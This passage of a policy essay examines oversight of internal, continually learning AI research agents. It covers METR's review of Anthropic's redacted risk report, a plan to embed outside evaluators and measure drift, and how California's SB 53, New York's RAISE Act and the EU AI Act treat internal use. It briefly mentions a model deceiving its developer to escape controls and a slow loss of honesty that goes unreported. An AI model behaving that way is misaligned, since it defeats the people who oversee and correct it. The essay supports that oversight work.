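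Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is far more than the measured increase in progress, perhaps because other parts of research still take time, or because people overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had found that a survey of staff provided little evidence for Anthropic's conclusions about the risks of automated research, citing the survey's small sample and earlier findings that people answer such questions inaccurately.

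Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could believe that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. In the snapshot scenario, outsiders would always be in this position, because they would know how good the public version was but would have to guess how far ahead the internal one had moved.

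METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would both show competitors how to go faster and reveal commercial secrets.

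That is a fair objection to publishing everything, and it would be a stronger one to publishing a method for making agents learn without limits. It is a weaker reason to withhold such information from evaluators who have agreed to protect it. Outside reviewers can also reach different conclusions from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

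A single 11-week assessment can't keep track of an agent that changes every day. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and follow measurements such as the share of research that Claude leads. For a learning agent, they would also need to measure how far it had drifted from the last fully tested checkpoint, and to see what happened when the drift reached the limit.

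### What the law requires before release

Most AI rules begin to apply when a company offers a product to others. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also covers internal use. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. They must review their safeguards before using a model extensively within the company, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks.

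The law doesn't limit how far an internal agent may drift or require a new test after a certain amount of learning. A developer could satisfy much of the law with a framework that handles these questions badly. But if a developer promised in its framework to retest an agent when its drift reached a set limit, the state could enforce that promise, because developers must follow the frameworks they publish.

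SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Both conditions are open to dispute, and a slow loss of honesty that never produced a dramatic event might not be reportable.

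In the Aether scenario, giving trusted partners access to the internal agent could count as deployment under SB 53, which covers giving a model to an outside party unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If a hospital used the agent for cancer research, the agent would probably fall under the law's rules for released models, which require a public report on a new or substantially modified model. The law doesn't specify how many nights of learning count as a substantial modification.

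New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, so it doesn't yet restrict anyone's internal agents. It follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. An agent that updates daily could go through about three more versions before the report is due, compared with about fifteen under California's deadline.

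The EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover research and development on a model before the model reaches the market. Its recitals also exclude a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that writes the code for a commercial model might not qualify for the second exclusion, since the product depends on its work.

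Whether the EU AI Act covers an internal agent could depend on whether the company has released snapshots of it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider's further development of a model counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. If a company sold a snapshot and kept training the original, the internal agent might therefore fall under the same duties to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that never sold a snapshot, like OpenBrain with Agent-2, would have a better argument that the Act didn't apply. It could then have fewer duties than a company that sold one, even though outsiders would know less about what its agent had learned.
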